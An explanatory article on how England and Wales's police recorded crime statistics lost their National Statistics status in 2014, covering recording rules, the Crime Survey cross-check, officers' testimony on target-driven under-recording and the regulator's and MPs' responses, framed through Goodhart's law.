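# How police recorded crime in England and Wales lost its National Statistics status

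## Two counts of crime, and the targets set on one of them

Police recorded crime is the count of offences that police forces in England and Wales record and report to the Home Office, the interior ministry. Scotland and Northern Ireland collect and publish their own crime statistics. For years the count carried the National Statistics mark, which is given to official figures that comply with a statutory code of practice. In November 2013 serving and former officers told the Public Administration Committee, a committee of MPs, how police manipulated the figures to meet targets. The UK Statistics Authority, which grants the mark, withdrew it in January 2014, and the committee published its report, *Caught red-handed* (2014), on 9 April. Recording has become much more accurate since then, but in July 2026 the figures still had no mark. The case has become a standard example of Goodhart's law,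 that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The Authority's regulatory arm, now the Office for Statistics Regulation, reviews official figures for trustworthiness, quality and value before it grants the mark. According to the regulator's *Accredited official statistics*, it adopted the present name, "accredited official statistics", in September 2023 because users did not understand the old one. The regulator suspends the mark if the producer can fix serious faults within a year. If it cancels the mark instead, the producer needs a new assessment to regain it. Producers can still publish figures that have lost the mark, and the Office for National Statistics (ONS) publishes police recorded crime every quarter as official statistics without accreditation.

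### From a phone call to a published figure

If someone comes home to a forced window, finds their car and its keys gone, and rings the police, the call handler opens an incident log and gives it an opening code of burglary. Police must register every report, criminal or not, on an auditable system, but forces do this in different ways, according to *Crime recording process*, a guide from the police inspectorate, HMICFRS. Some log every call as an incident and send an officer, who decides at the scene whether a crime has taken place. Others enter an obvious crime directly in the crime system, without creating an incident log. The log helps anyone checking the count later because it preserves what the caller reported before an officer classified it.

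Police then decide whether to record the crime, using a test that dates from April 2002, when all forces adopted the National Crime Recording Standard. For an offence against an identified victim, they must record a crime if, on the balance of probability, the events the victim describes would be a crime in law and there is no credible evidence to the contrary. The threshold is deliberately low, and in most cases the victim's belief that a crime occurred is enough to meet it. An officer may not refuse to record a crime because the householder will not give a name, does not want an investigation or cannot prove what happened. The test is stricter for offences against the state, such as drug possession, where police need evidence for each element of the offence before they record it. Under the present rules, police must record the burglary within 24 hours of the officer deciding that it is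 a crime.

The Home Office Counting Rules then determine which offence to record and how many crimes to count. A court could convict the thief of both burglary and car theft, but with one victim and one offender, the force records one crime. With two victims, it would record two. If the intruder had also hit the householder, police in England and Wales would still record one crime, whereas Scottish police would record two, according to ONS's *User guide to crime statistics for England and Wales* (2026). Even when a force follows every rule, its total therefore depends on a counting convention and is not a tally of criminal acts. The total is good enough for comparisons over time as long as everyone keeps to the convention.

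The crime record stays open while police investigate. They may close it as a detection, which means they count the crime as solved, for instance because they have charged or cautioned someone. They may also cancel it because no crime took place, which was known for years as no-criming. To cancel a record, police need additional verifiable information, such as the discovery that a "stolen" watch was behind the sofa. Doubt is not enough, so in an example from HMICFRS, the record of a reported rape has to stay open when investigators remain unclear whether an offence took place.

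A cancelled crime drops out of the statistics, but the Home Office collects the number of cancellations from each force. There is no such figure for reports that were never recorded as crimes. ONS warns that cancellations are a poor guide to a force's honesty. A force that records everything as a crime at first contact will cancel many crimes later, while one that keeps reports as incidents until it has looked into them will cancel few.

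Each force has a crime registrar, who trains officers in the rules, audits records and makes the final decision on whether a crime is recorded or removed from the records. The registrar must be outside operational command, so that the decision isn't made by a commander whose burglary figures it would affect. The registrar still answers to a chief officer, which limits this independence.

Every month the 43 territorial forces and the British Transport Police send their data to the Home Office. Analysts there compare each offence total with earlier years, look for unusual numbers of cancellations and for expired offence codes, and query anything odd with the force, which may resubmit. Once a quarter they pass the figures to ONS, whose statisticians run further comparisons (flagging, for example, any change of at least 50% that also exceeds 100 offences) and publish about 14 weeks after the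 quarter ends. These checks are good at finding slips and sudden breaks but can do little about steady under-recording, because they start from the crimes that a force has submitted. If a force left one burglary in ten out of its records every year for a decade, the omissions would cause no sudden change in its figures.

Before 2002, police forces had no common rule on whether to record a reported crime, although the Counting Rules had long governed how they counted and classified crimes. The Home Office minister John Denham acknowledged in a written answer in Hansard (2002), the official record of Parliament, that recording policy had varied from force to force. According to the Home Office's *Counting Rules for Recorded Crime* (2013), research in 2000 had exposed the inconsistency, above all in the share of incidents that forces recorded as crimes. *The National Crime Recording Standard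 (NCRS)*, an official briefing on the new rules, reports that inspectors found recording rates ranging from 55% to 82% across eight forces.

In response, the Association of Chief Police Officers drew up the standard with the Home Office. Ministers told Parliament that external audits came with it (Hansard, 2003), but these later lapsed. The standard raised the number of recorded crimes, as had a change in April 1998 that added some less serious offences and made the count depend more on the number of victims. According to ONS's *Crime in England and Wales QMI* (2026), official comparisons therefore start at the year to March 2003.

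### The count the police do not control

The Crime Survey for England and Wales instead asks people about crimes committed against them. Interviewers visit a random sample of households, select one person aged 16 or over in each, and ask about the previous 12 months, including crimes that nobody reported to the police. Trained coders then decide whether each account describes a crime and, if so, which one. The survey first ran in 1982, and the wording of its core questions has stayed constant. In the year to March 2026 it was based on 31,350 interviews.

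Each count misses many crimes that the other includes. The police can record only what comes to their attention, and by the survey's estimate victims reported only 42% of comparable crimes in the year to March 2026. The survey misses homicide, crimes against businesses, tourists and people in care homes, and offences without a direct victim, such as possession of drugs or weapons. It also had no questions about fraud until October 2015. Its headline figure excludes sexual offences. Many victims will not disclose these to an interviewer in their own home, so respondents answer questions about them privately on a tablet, and ONS reports the results separately.

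The survey also has ordinary problems, such as people forgetting incidents or placing them in the wrong year. ONS caps the number of repeat incidents it counts for one victim, which makes the trend steadier but lowers the estimate of violence. The response rate, once above 70%, was 48% in the latest year. The survey lost its own quality mark in July 2022 because of low response after the pandemic, and regained it following a review in October 2024. ONS has found that the lower response has had little effect on the reliability of the estimates.

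Still, the survey is a useful check on the police figures because nothing a police officer writes down can alter its result. Interviewers also ask whether the police came to know about each crime. Statisticians can therefore take the offences that both sources cover, estimate how many of them victims reported, and divide the number that police recorded by that estimate. If police recorded every reported crime, the ratio would be about one, though not exactly, because the police categories include some victims, such as children, whom the survey leaves out. A falling ratio suggests that police are recording a smaller share of the crimes reported to them, and a growing gap between the two counts later became part of the case against the police figures.

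The check can help to show that recording has slipped nationally, but it is much less able to show which forces are responsible, because the survey's sample in each area is small. When the Home Office ran the survey, it aimed for at least 1,000 interviews in every police force area. When ONS took over in April 2012, the sample fell from 46,000 households to 35,000, partly because of spending cuts and partly because ministers had abolished central targets for police forces. The minimum is now 585 interviews per area. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales*, the survey is the best source on long-term trends in the crimes it covers, while the police figures are a better indicator of police activity than of trends in crime.

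### Targets on the police count

Governments nevertheless set their crime targets largely on the police count. It is practical for this purpose because it arrives monthly for every force and every offence, which a survey cannot match. *The National Crime Recording Standard (NCRS)* lists assessing relative police performance among the reasons for recording crime. A few lines later, it states that the standard itself contains no targets for officers.

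The classic warning against such uses comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing in 1975 about British monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives his original wording as "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, traces the popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. That paper, *'Improving ratings'*, was about the auditing of British universities.

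Goodhart's version fits policing more exactly. The regularity is the relation between the crimes people report and the crimes police record. Even if this relation is imperfect, a fall in recorded crime is decent evidence of a fall in crime, as long as the relation is stable and victims keep reporting at the same rate. But once a commander's standing depends on the recorded figure, the commander has a reason to change the relation. In *Intelligent Policing*, Guilfoyle borrows a list from the writer Donald Wheeler of what people do under pressure to meet a target: they improve the system, distort the system or distort the data. Guilfoyle, a police officer strongly opposed to numerical targets, regards harmful effects as certain, which seems a stronger claim than a collection of examples can support. The list is still useful, because police have far more control over their records than over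 the amount of crime.

The pressure built up over two decades. The Cambridge master's thesis *Managing Police Performance in England and Wales* (Parkinson, 2012) begins its account in 1983, when the Home Office first asked forces to set objectives. The inspectorate later began to publish comparisons between forces, and no force wanted to come bottom. West Yorkshire Police began monitoring individual officers in 1998, and national performance indicators followed in 1999, with what Parkinson calls crude league tables.

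The Police Reform Act 2002 then gave the Home Secretary power to set annual performance targets for the police. National targets led to further targets at force, local, team and sometimes personal level. Guilfoyle reproduces some from a 2008 British Transport Police plan, which aimed to cut crime by at least 2%, detect at least 28% of offences and achieve at least 14.5 detections per officer. It is unclear how these figures were chosen.

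In the same year that the recording standard required officers to record more of what victims reported, ministers gained the power to demand that recorded crime go down. A force that improved its recording could therefore look as if it was failing to control crime.

Targets for crime reduction and for detections also reinforce each other, because leaving out unsolved crimes helps a force meet both. If a force receives 1,000 genuine reports of burglary, records them all and solves 200, its detection rate is 20%. If it leaves out 100 that it has no hope of solving, recorded burglary is 10% lower and the detection rate rises to 22%, although the force has not prevented any burglaries or caught any more burglars. Wrongly cancelling those 100 crimes after recording them would have the same effect. Possession offences work differently, because police usually record and detect one at the same time,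 when they catch somebody with the drugs or the knife. A target for detections therefore rewards officers for looking for such offences, even if this raises total recorded crime.

Targets could also skew police work even when every record was accurate. Guilfoyle describes two garages, each attached to a house, that are identical except that only one has a door into the house. A break-in at that garage counted as a house burglary, which had its own target, and could bring detectives and a forensic examiner. After a break-in at the other, the owner might just get a crime number over the phone.

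After a policy paper in 2008, the Labour Home Secretary Jacqui Smith replaced the national targets with a single one, public confidence in the police. Theresa May, a Conservative, scrapped that in June 2010 and told the police that their mission was simply to cut crime. Guilfoyle called this just another top-down target and predicted that figures would soon be attached to it. May had set no figure, so the description is a little unfair, but the prediction was reasonable. Forces remained free to set their own targets, and from 2012 elected police and crime commissioners could do so too. London's police came to work towards a 20% reduction. National targets had been gone for more than three years when officers described manipulation to MPs in November 2013.

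### Discretion before targets

Criminologists had long doubted the police count. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Crime Statistics*, a comment on the MPs' report by someone who teaches the subject, says the only surprise is that anybody was surprised. At least fifty years of studies, in Britain and elsewhere, had concluded that what police record as crime depends on how they understand their own job. Keith Bottomley and Ken Pease argued more generally in 1986 that statistics are more prone to distortion when people see them as a reflection on those whose actions they describe. This can happen without a numerical target, as long as the figures make somebody look good or bad. *Crime Statistics* applies the point to ministers too, who had lost responsibility for publishing crime statistics because people did not trust them to present the results honestly.

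The popular form of Goodhart's law describes a good measure spoiled by a target, so it fits the police count imperfectly. The eight forces with recording rates between 55% and 82% fell short before the Police Reform Act. But that finding cannot show how forces record crime without pressure, because they were already under pressure from league tables by 2000. The older studies are better evidence, and they suggest that targets gave officers a stronger motive to use discretion they had always had.

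## How officers said the figures were changed

Four police witnesses gave evidence to the Public Administration Committee on 19 November 2013 (*Oral evidence*, 2013). James Patrick was a serving constable in the Metropolitan Police (the Met), which covers most of London. He had worked as an intelligence analyst and then in specialist posts at the Met, where he studied its data on burglary and sexual offences. Peter Barron, a retired Met detective chief superintendent, knew how commanders handled the daily figures. Rodger Patrick, no relation to James, was a former chief inspector in the West Midlands who had written a doctoral thesis on how police manipulate performance figures. Paul Ford spoke for the Police Federation, the staff association for officers below the senior ranks, and much of his evidence came from its members.

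James Patrick had raised his concerns inside the Met for three years, as far up as assistant commissioners. The law stopped officers from complaining about their own force to the Independent Police Complaints Commission, and he said the Met had refused him permission to speak to another committee of MPs that January. He lived in the constituency of Bernard Jenkin, who chaired the Public Administration Committee, and went to see him about a disciplinary case that the Met had brought. Jenkin later told the Commons that the other witnesses "all fully corroborated" Patrick's analysis, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police Recorded Crime Statistics Debate* (2014). This slightly overstated their support, because they recognised the practices Patrick described but none of them had checked his numbers.

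### Keeping crimes out of the count

Officers call the main group of techniques "cuffing", after the magician who makes things vanish up a sleeve. The simplest method is to disbelieve the victim and record nothing. Police can also log a stolen phone as lost property, or record break-ins to five or six cars with different owners in one street as a single crime, although the rules require one crime for each victim. They can also record a crime as something less serious, such as a burglary as theft or an attempted burglary as criminal damage.

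Barron said officers repeatedly rang robbery victims to persuade them that nobody had used force and that their property had just fallen out of a bag. He also said police recorded chisel marks on a window four storeys up as criminal damage, though they were obviously from an attempted burglary. As a result, the victim would get nothing, although burglary victims were entitled to a set package of support.

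Some forces made it policy to doubt victims' reports. *Written Evidence from Dr Rodger Patrick* traces this to a government drive against street robbery in the early 2000s. Officers running the drive noticed that some people reported stolen phones late, in order to claim on insurance, and decided that a high proportion of robbery reports were false. Forces began to ask victims for proof. The parents of a Birmingham schoolboy robbed at gunpoint said they had to either sign a form admitting a false report and pay £80 or face a court summons. A whistleblower in the *Daily Mail* said officers in Norfolk were told not to record criminal damage unless the victim could show that it wasn't an accident.

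Rodger Patrick argues that these policies reversed the meaning of the 2002 recording standard. He says police originally had to accept a victim's word and apply the balance-of-probability test only to reports from third parties. This is doubtful, because the wording he quotes does not distinguish between victims and third parties. But the standard did not allow police to demand proof from victims, and the Norfolk instruction would have breached it under any interpretation.

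James Patrick said he first saw downgrading on a London response team. Officers there moved clear street robberies into a category called "theft-snatch", even when CCTV footage showed the robbery taking place. The Home Office did not recognise the category, he said, so these crimes appeared in neither the robbery figures nor those for theft from the person. Some internal reports showed a 400% rise in street robbery, but a couple of days later the same reports showed robbery flat and theft-snatch sharply up.

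Met analysts also told him that as many as 300 burglaries could disappear from a report within a couple of weeks, after managers intervened. Some of this could be legitimate, because police should reclassify a crime when they learn more about it. But honest corrections should upgrade some crimes as well as downgrade others, and he gave no count of crimes that managers had upgraded.

Ford also said officers could arrest someone for being drunk and disorderly, which does not count towards recorded crime, when they would ordinarily have used a public order offence that does.

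### The missing sexual offences

The most serious allegations concerned rape. In July 2013 James Patrick reviewed sexual offences that the Met had recorded and then cancelled, or "no-crimed". He thought that about 80% of those decisions were wrong. From investigators' notes, he concluded that some officers had set out to undermine the victim's account before looking at anything else. Staff in the unit that checked crime reports told him that officers were "chancing it" when they asked for no-crimes. The staff blamed this partly on ignorance of the Counting Rules and partly on a feeling that an unsolved sexual offence looked bad, which led officers to cite a victim's mental health or vulnerability as grounds for cancelling the record.

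The Met also had a category called "crime-related incidents", which officers could properly use when a third party, such as another agency, reported an offence and the victim had not yet confirmed it. James Patrick judged that 70% of the sexual offences in this category were plainly crimes. He said some officers left a case there until they had solved it and only then recorded a crime, so the case entered the statistics as solved without ever having counted as an unsolved rape.

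He combined the two error rates with a year of data and estimated that the Met under-recorded rape and serious sexual offences by 22% to 25%. The estimate is one analyst's work, and he called the 80% his professional opinion and did not tell the committee how many files he had read. He also argued that the estimate must be fairly accurate because correcting for the errors returned crime levels to their statistical norm, but this is weak support because he had worked out the norm himself from the same kind of data.

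A better reason to take the estimate seriously comes from the Public Administration Select Committee's *Oral evidence* (2014), the transcript of a hearing that January. The Met's commissioner, Sir Bernard Hogan-Howe, agreed that about 25% of reports did not end up as recorded sexual offences, and disputed only whether that was wrong. On his figure, 100 reports would produce 75 recorded offences and leave out 25. If James Patrick was right that 70% to 80% of such decisions were mistaken, between 17 and 20 genuine offences were missing, equal to roughly a quarter of the number recorded. The estimate therefore depends mostly on Patrick's reading of the files, which somebody else could check.

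Hogan-Howe replied that recorded rapes would not have risen by about 1,000 a year if there had been a systematic attempt to suppress reports. But recorded rapes can rise even if police leave out a constant share of reports, as long as more victims come forward. He attributed some of the latest increase to historical allegations made after the revelations about the broadcaster Jimmy Savile.

### Solving crimes on paper

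Civitas' *Police failure to record crime under-estimated by HMIC*, a think tank's summary of Rodger Patrick's work, reports his view that under-recording is the most common form of manipulation. Other techniques inflate detections. In "nodding", an offender admits to a string of crimes in return for a favour, such as a less serious charge. Detectives might fetch a convicted burglar from prison and drive around while the prisoner nodded at houses they had supposedly broken into. Patrick told the Public Administration Committee that the inducements on these trips sometimes included alcohol and sex.

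"Stitching" means blaming somebody for a crime without proper evidence, traditionally by inventing a confession. He thought this had become rarer, but that cautions and informal warnings had made a milder version easy because no court tests the evidence. Police sometimes counted a crime as solved on the basis of a warning the supposed offender did not know about.

In "skewing", commanders assign officers to work covered by performance measures, such as burglary, at the expense of rape or child protection. This does not require a false record. Rodger Patrick said that forces sometimes moved officers from inner cities to richer areas where crimes were easier to solve, generally without intending to distort anything.

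Skewing can also raise recorded crime. In the 2000s the Labour government had a national target for "offences brought to justice", under which a caution or a warning for cannabis possession counted as much as a burglar's conviction. Minor offences were the easiest way to meet the target, and officers who went looking for them pushed recorded crime up, whereas cuffing lowered it. Tom Winsor, the chief inspector of constabulary, gave the Public Administration Select Committee a similar example. He said some forces wanted three arrests a week from new recruits, who could pursue three burglars or pick up three students with cannabis on a campus.

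*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, a 2018 paper by Manheim and Garrabrant, distinguishes four ways in which a measure can fail under pressure. Most of the police techniques belong to the adversarial kind, in which people exploit the measure for their own goals. Cuffing also fits the causal kind, because lowering the recorded figure does not reduce crime, even though a fall in crime would lower the figure. The regressional kind needs no dishonesty, because rewarding a good figure also rewards luck. One of the MPs, Kelvin Hopkins, recalled a police commander who expected burglary to rise because three local burglars had just left prison. A commander in charge before that rise would have looked better than one in charge after it, whatever either of them did. The testimony has no clear example of the remaining kind, extremal failure, in which a relation that holds in ordinary conditions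 breaks down at extreme values.

For anyone using the statistics, it matters whether a practice makes the records false. Cuffing, wrongful no-criming, nodding and stitching all produce false records. An auditor who compares those records with the original calls and case files can find at least some of the errors, and better recording would prevent them. Skewing can leave the records entirely accurate. If police concentrate on burglary, recorded burglary may fall because there is less of it, while a rape investigation is neglected. No audit of burglary records would reveal that neglect, and better recording would not fix it.

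### From the mayor's target to an officer's pay

In London the pressure came from the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime, which wanted a 20% cut in crime over four years. James Patrick said each rank, from the commissioner down, passed this pressure on to the one below. For inspectors, sergeants and constables, it became part of their appraisals. Officers had to meet annual targets to move up the pay scale, and those seeking promotion had to show that they had reduced or improved something. Borough commanders and chief officers had once received cash bonuses for cutting crime, although Hogan-Howe said these had stopped.

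Nobody needed to order officers to falsify records, and Ford knew of no memos that did. Barron described boroughs that could "afford" only so many burglaries a day or robberies a week. At the daily meeting, managers went through individual crimes looking for ways to count them as something other than a priority offence. The crime registrar should have been able to stop this, but Barron said chief officers overruled most registrars or gave their staff other work. Officers who objected tended not to get promoted.

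Barron thought the mayor's office believed it was asking for 20% fewer victims, while senior officers heard an instruction to record 20% fewer crimes. Suppose people report 1,000 crimes to a force that records 90% of them, or 900. A 20% cut would bring the figure down to 720. The force could reach that by recording only 72% of reports, with just as many victims as before. It could also reach 720 through a mix of real and false progress, if reported crime fell by 10% to 900 and the force recorded 80% of it.

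Stephen Greenhalgh, London's deputy mayor for policing, rejected much of this account at the Public Administration Select Committee. James Patrick had repeated a story that a cut of about 20% was meant to take two mayoral terms, but a speechwriter had mistakenly promised it in one. Greenhalgh denied this. He said the target covered only seven types of crime, including the lesser offences to which police might downgrade a burglary or robbery, so downgrading would not help them meet it. He also said that the share of these crimes that the Met no-crimed had fallen from 3% to 2% since the target began, and that crime-related incidents had stayed at about 5%. Hogan-Howe added that, across all offences, there were too few no-crimes to account for the fall in crime, even if every one was wrong.

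These are good arguments against the claim of wholesale no-criming, but they do not address cases where an officer writes off a report as lost property or never logs it as a crime. They do weaken the link between the 20% target and the worst allegations. The target excluded rape and other sexual offences, where James Patrick's figures were most alarming, and the robbery downgrades he described dated from 2011 to 2012, mostly before the target existed. For rape, the more likely motive was pressure to show a high detection rate. Greenhalgh said such pressure had distorted the Met's behaviour in the past, and that he had therefore set no detection targets.

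Theresa May's abolition of national targets in 2010 removed only one source of pressure. James Patrick said it had meant "absolutely nothing" at the Met, because managers still had a scorecard with targets and running totals. Police and crime commissioners could set their own targets and dismiss a chief constable who missed them. Nottinghamshire's commissioner, Paddy Tipping, had asked for a 10% cut in crime and told the Public Administration Committee that crime reduction was the only target that interested the Home Secretary. Essex's commissioner, Nick Alston, had dropped numerical targets, but thought that years of weekly targets had left officers believing their bosses still expected them to drive the figures down.

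Two years later, Curtis (2015) found much the same in *The use of targets in policing*, a review for the Home Secretary. Most forces had given up hard numerical targets, but supervisors still set them for their own teams, in some cases because they had never managed performance any other way. Burglary and car crime still came first in many performance reports. One chief inspector admitted to chasing figures and said "as long as numbers go in the right direction I don't care". The review is good evidence that such attitudes survived, but it doesn't reliably show how common they were, because Curtis was a known opponent of targets and the 6,000 officers and staff who answered the survey had chosen to do so.

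### Evidence from outside the hearing

The Crime Survey, which the Home Office once used to estimate recording rates, gave the witnesses some support. In figures from 2006 that Rodger Patrick quotes, the estimated rate had fallen in one year from 77% to 64% for burglary, from 62% to 54% for bicycle theft and from 53% to 44% for robbery. Patrick says the Home Office then stopped publishing the estimates, and he infers that it did so because they were falling. The survey's limits make the exact levels uncertain, but a drop in all three rates is hard to dismiss. The drop does not explain why officers recorded less.

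Inspectors could learn more about the reasons by reading the files. In Gwent they examined 120 incidents and found that police had wrongly closed 17 without recording a crime. Rodger Patrick took this as a sign of cuffing, although a careless officer could make the same mistakes.

Kent provides the best evidence, because its police and crime commissioner, Ann Barnes, asked the inspectorate for an independent review soon after taking office. The 2013 report, which MPs quoted to the force's deputy chief constable, Alan Pughsley, found that Kent had made about nine in ten recording decisions correctly. But in a small sample of crimes cancelled as "no-crimes", more than a quarter had been cancelled wrongly, including cases of rape, robbery and violence. Inspectors also found that a target-driven culture had, until recently, led some officers to pursue crimes that were easy to solve over more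 serious ones. Pughsley confirmed that this had meant running low-level drug operations.

The error rate for no-crimes was far below the 80% James Patrick reported for sexual offences at the Met. This does not refute him, because the two samples covered different crimes, but it is a reason not to apply his figure to other forces or offences.

Pughsley insisted that the wrong no-crimes were honest mistakes, and the inspection had led to no misconduct referrals. Under questioning, he accepted that officers had been chasing targets and that this was wrong, but said it was neither dishonest nor criminal. That distinction is fair for the drug operations, which were lawful and produced accurate records. It is less convincing for the no-crimes, because a file can show that a decision broke the rules without showing what the officer intended.

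Barnes pointed out that an earlier national review, published in January 2012, had found Kent's recording accurate in almost all cases. The later inspection used a different method. In four further checks, Kent's own analyst followed crimes from the first call to the final outcome, listening to how people had reported them, and found compliance of 95% to 98%. Barnes doubted that Kent was any worse than other forces and wanted inspectors to test them all the same way. By January 2014 the inspectorate had begun to examine all 43 forces.

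## The quality mark withdrawn and Parliament's report, 2014

On 15 January 2014, before the inspectors had finished their work, the UK Statistics Authority withdrew the National Statistics mark from police recorded crime. Six days later its chair, Sir Andrew Dilnot, explained the decision to the Public Administration Committee. Norman Baker, the Home Office minister for crime prevention, told the same hearing that the Authority had in a sense acted too soon, because the inspectorate's interim report was due in April, but that he understood why.

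The decision appeared in the Authority's Assessment Report 268. According to the extracts in Shaw's *UKSA Downgrades Police Crime Statistics* (2014), the Authority thought that accumulating evidence suggested the underlying data might not be reliable. It objected more specifically that ONS did not know enough about the quality of the data to assure users that the figures met their needs, or to warn them fully of the limitations. The Authority typically gives a producer three months to meet its requirements, but it judged that ONS could not gather the information in that time, so it removed the mark at once. In a letter quoted in Public Sector Executive's *Police statistics ‘may not be reliable’* (2014), Dilnot said the mark would not be restored until ONS, working with bodies such as the Home Office and the inspectorate, could demonstrate the quality of the data.

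### The evidence behind the decision

Dilnot gave MPs four reasons, and the one backed by national figures came from ONS itself. In January 2013, nine months after ONS took over the crime statistics, its head of crime statistics, John Flatley, and a colleague published a comparison of the police count with the Crime Survey. Dilnot said that for the offences both sources cover (the "comparable subset"), the number of crimes police recorded had fallen in five years from 92% to 70% of the number victims reported.

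Recorded crime had fallen by 33% and the survey's estimate by 17%, according to a news story about the paper archived on News Sniffer. That difference alone would lower the ratio by about a fifth, which is most of the drop Dilnot described. ONS concluded that the police figures might overstate the fall in crime, though both sources showed crime falling.

*Crime is up* (2018), by the Police Foundation, a policing think tank, gives a longer series in which the decline looks less severe. From 1981 to 1999, police recorded only five or six comparable crimes for every ten that victims had reported. The ratio jumped to about nine in ten after the 2002 recording standard, peaked in 2003/04 and had fallen to about seven in ten by 2012/13, which was still higher than in the 1990s.

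Dilnot's main concern was the lack of audits. The Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, had checked forces' crime records every year until 2007-08. Reports going back to 2006 had stressed the need for regular independent audits. The Home Office had suggested that it and the inspectorate would carry them out, but they never did on a large scale. Dilnot thought officials had seen recording improve and decided they could stop checking, when the point of an audit is that a force knows there will be another the next year.

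The timing supports him, because most of the fall in the ratio came after the audits ended. But other things changed in those years too. *Q&A* (2013), by the fact-checking organisation Full Fact, reported on the day the ONS paper came out that the Labour opposition had asked whether cuts to police budgets were to blame. The decline began years before the cuts, so they cannot have started it, although they may have made it worse.

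The other two reasons were the inspection of Kent and the officers' testimony to MPs. Inspectors had found about nine in ten of Kent's decisions correct. Dilnot said this did not seem "obviously all right", especially if other forces varied around that level. The testimony mattered partly because the Authority's own public consultation had produced no similar evidence, even though it drew more than three times as many responses as the previous one.

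The Authority could not tell from this evidence how many crimes were missing from the figures, or why. Flatley and his colleague had suggested several causes, including a target-driven culture, poor training in the Counting Rules, and officers confusing those rules with the standards for prosecuting a suspect. The chief officers' association, ACPO (2013), had reasonably called these hypotheses. Dilnot told MPs that the Authority could not say how much each had contributed. The Office for Statistics Regulation now lists among the evidence for the decision an estimate that 19% of reported crimes went unrecorded, but inspectors published that estimate ten months after the decision.

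The committee described the loss of the mark as a result of its inquiry, which is only partly right. The Authority first discussed a reassessment with ONS in January 2013 and began it in June, before the MPs started work. Dilnot said their evidence had helped the Authority to be sure, and that he did not know whether it would have made the same decision without them.

### Sixteen requirements

The Crime Survey kept its quality mark, and Paul Flynn, one of the MPs, asked whether the country should rely on it more. Flatley replied that the survey had about 650 respondents in each police force area and would need at least 6,000 to give reliable local estimates. Dilnot thought this expansion would cost £13.7 million. Without it, the survey could not replace the police count at local level.

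ONS had to meet 16 requirements to regain the mark for police recorded crime. Pullinger (2015), the National Statistician, listed them in *Police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales*, with the action ONS had taken on each. Most required ONS to explain matters such as who used the figures, how police revisions changed them, what each department did and how the survey's sample had shrunk. ONS also had to limit how many people saw the figures before publication.

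A few requirements went further. ONS had to collect information about the quality of the data forces submitted and consider, in light of the inspectorate's audit, whether it could produce good enough statistics from them at all. It also had to consider whether recording practices differed so much between forces that a national total was unsuitable. But all 16 requirements applied to ONS, and none could make a police force record more of the crimes reported to it.

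Bernard Silverman, the Home Office's chief scientific adviser, was encouraged that so much of the list of requirements was about documentation. He told MPs that the figures were "not that far from where we should be". When Jenkin, the committee's chair, reminded him that the Met was thought to have misrecorded 25% of sexual offences, Silverman conceded that this was not acceptable. He was right about the list, but its length and contents were a poor guide to how many crimes were missing. ONS acted on most of the requirements within about a year, but Pullinger still postponed applying for the mark because inspectors had by then found an unacceptable level of under-recording.

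Chief Constable Jeff Farrar said in a statement from ACPO (2014) that chief officers were "very disappointed" because they were already trying to make the figures more transparent.

The Authority then applied the same reasoning to Scotland. *Statistics on recorded crime in Scotland* (UK Statistics Authority) explains that it reassessed the figures partly because of the English case and partly because Scotland now had a single police force. That force audited its own crime records but reported the results only internally and to its oversight body. The Authority refused to confer the National Statistics mark because there was no systematic, independent and published audit to show that the data were reliable. It did not find that Scottish police were under-recording crime. The Scottish Government had also neglected routine duties that most producers meet, such as publishing the minutes of key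 meetings.

### Why the mark survived in 2011

The Authority had assessed the crime statistics for England and Wales in April 2011 and let them keep the mark. Its approval was in effect conditional on five improvements, according to the National Academies' *Modernizing Crime Statistics* (2018), a report on reforming US crime statistics. The most important was more information about the quality of the police figures, including how consistently police recorded and classified crimes. Jil Matheson, then National Statistician, also reviewed crime statistics that year and recommended regular audits after finding no convincing evidence that strong independent audits were in place.

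Dilnot told the Public Administration Committee that the decision had been proper at the time. The Audit Commission had only recently stopped its audits, the Home Office had suggested that others would follow, and nobody had yet shown how far the two counts had diverged. The Authority was also working through more than 1,000 sets of statistics for the first time, without giving priority to the riskiest. But he regretted how slowly the Authority had moved after January 2013, and thought it could have reported about six months sooner.

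This is a reasonable defence of the original approval, but it explains the next two years less well. The Authority had asked for better evidence on quality and left the mark in place while the promised audits did not appear. The growing gap was also easier to find than Dilnot implied. The Home Office had once published estimates of recording rates, and the calculation could be repeated without a whistleblower. The estimates from 2006 already showed sharp falls for burglary and robbery.

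Good rules may also have reassured people. In 2013, ONS was still describing the police recording system as one of the best in the world. Matheson defended part of this claim on the grounds that many countries had no common recording standard and no registrars to enforce one. Flatley added that in many places police recorded a crime only if a prosecution took place. Both points concerned the system's design and did not address the doubts about whether officers followed the rules.

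### What the MPs concluded

The committee published *Caught red-handed* on 9 April 2014. It found strong evidence that police under-recorded crime in many areas, particularly rape and other sexual offences, and blamed lax compliance with the national standard. Full Fact's *Police crime figures* (2014) pointed out that the committee still accepted that crime was falling. The committee thought the police figures might have exaggerated the speed of the fall.

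The figures for no-criming were among the most striking. In a later debate, recorded in Hansard's *Police Recorded Crime Statistics* (2014), Jenkin said that Lincolnshire had no-crimed 26% of reported rapes in 2012-13 and Merseyside only 4%, against a national average of 11.9%. The committee wanted the Home Office to explain the disparities within two months. The disparities are a good reason to look at the files, but they don't prove dishonesty, because forces record crimes at different stages.

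After criticism from inspectors, Northumbria Police reviewed all 153 rape cases that it had no-crimed since October 2011 and reopened 54 of them as crimes, according to the local MP Nicholas Brown. In about a third of the cases, then, the force no longer stood by its decision that there had been no crime, though reopening a case does not establish that a rape took place.

The MPs considered numerical targets the main reason for misrecording. They described the evidence that targets distort recording as incontrovertible and called leadership by targets a "flawed leadership model". They said the attitudes behind misrecording had become ingrained, even among senior officers. Yet they also asked the inspectorate to find out how much misrecording came from performance culture, poor understanding of the rules, inadequate training or deliberate malpractice. The testimony gave them good reason to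 think that targets distorted some records, but they had no way to rank the causes. Two professors on the official Crime Statistics Advisory Committee, Stephen Shute and Mike Hough, had told them that the causes ranged from dishonest manipulation to misunderstanding.

Rape was the hardest case for the committee's explanation because, as Jenkin told the Commons when he presented the report, no force set a target for it (Hansard, *Public Administration Select Committee*, 2014). He argued that generations of officers had learned to downgrade crimes to improve the figures, and that the habit had spread to offences without targets. This is plausible, but the records would look much the same if officers had simply disbelieved victims.

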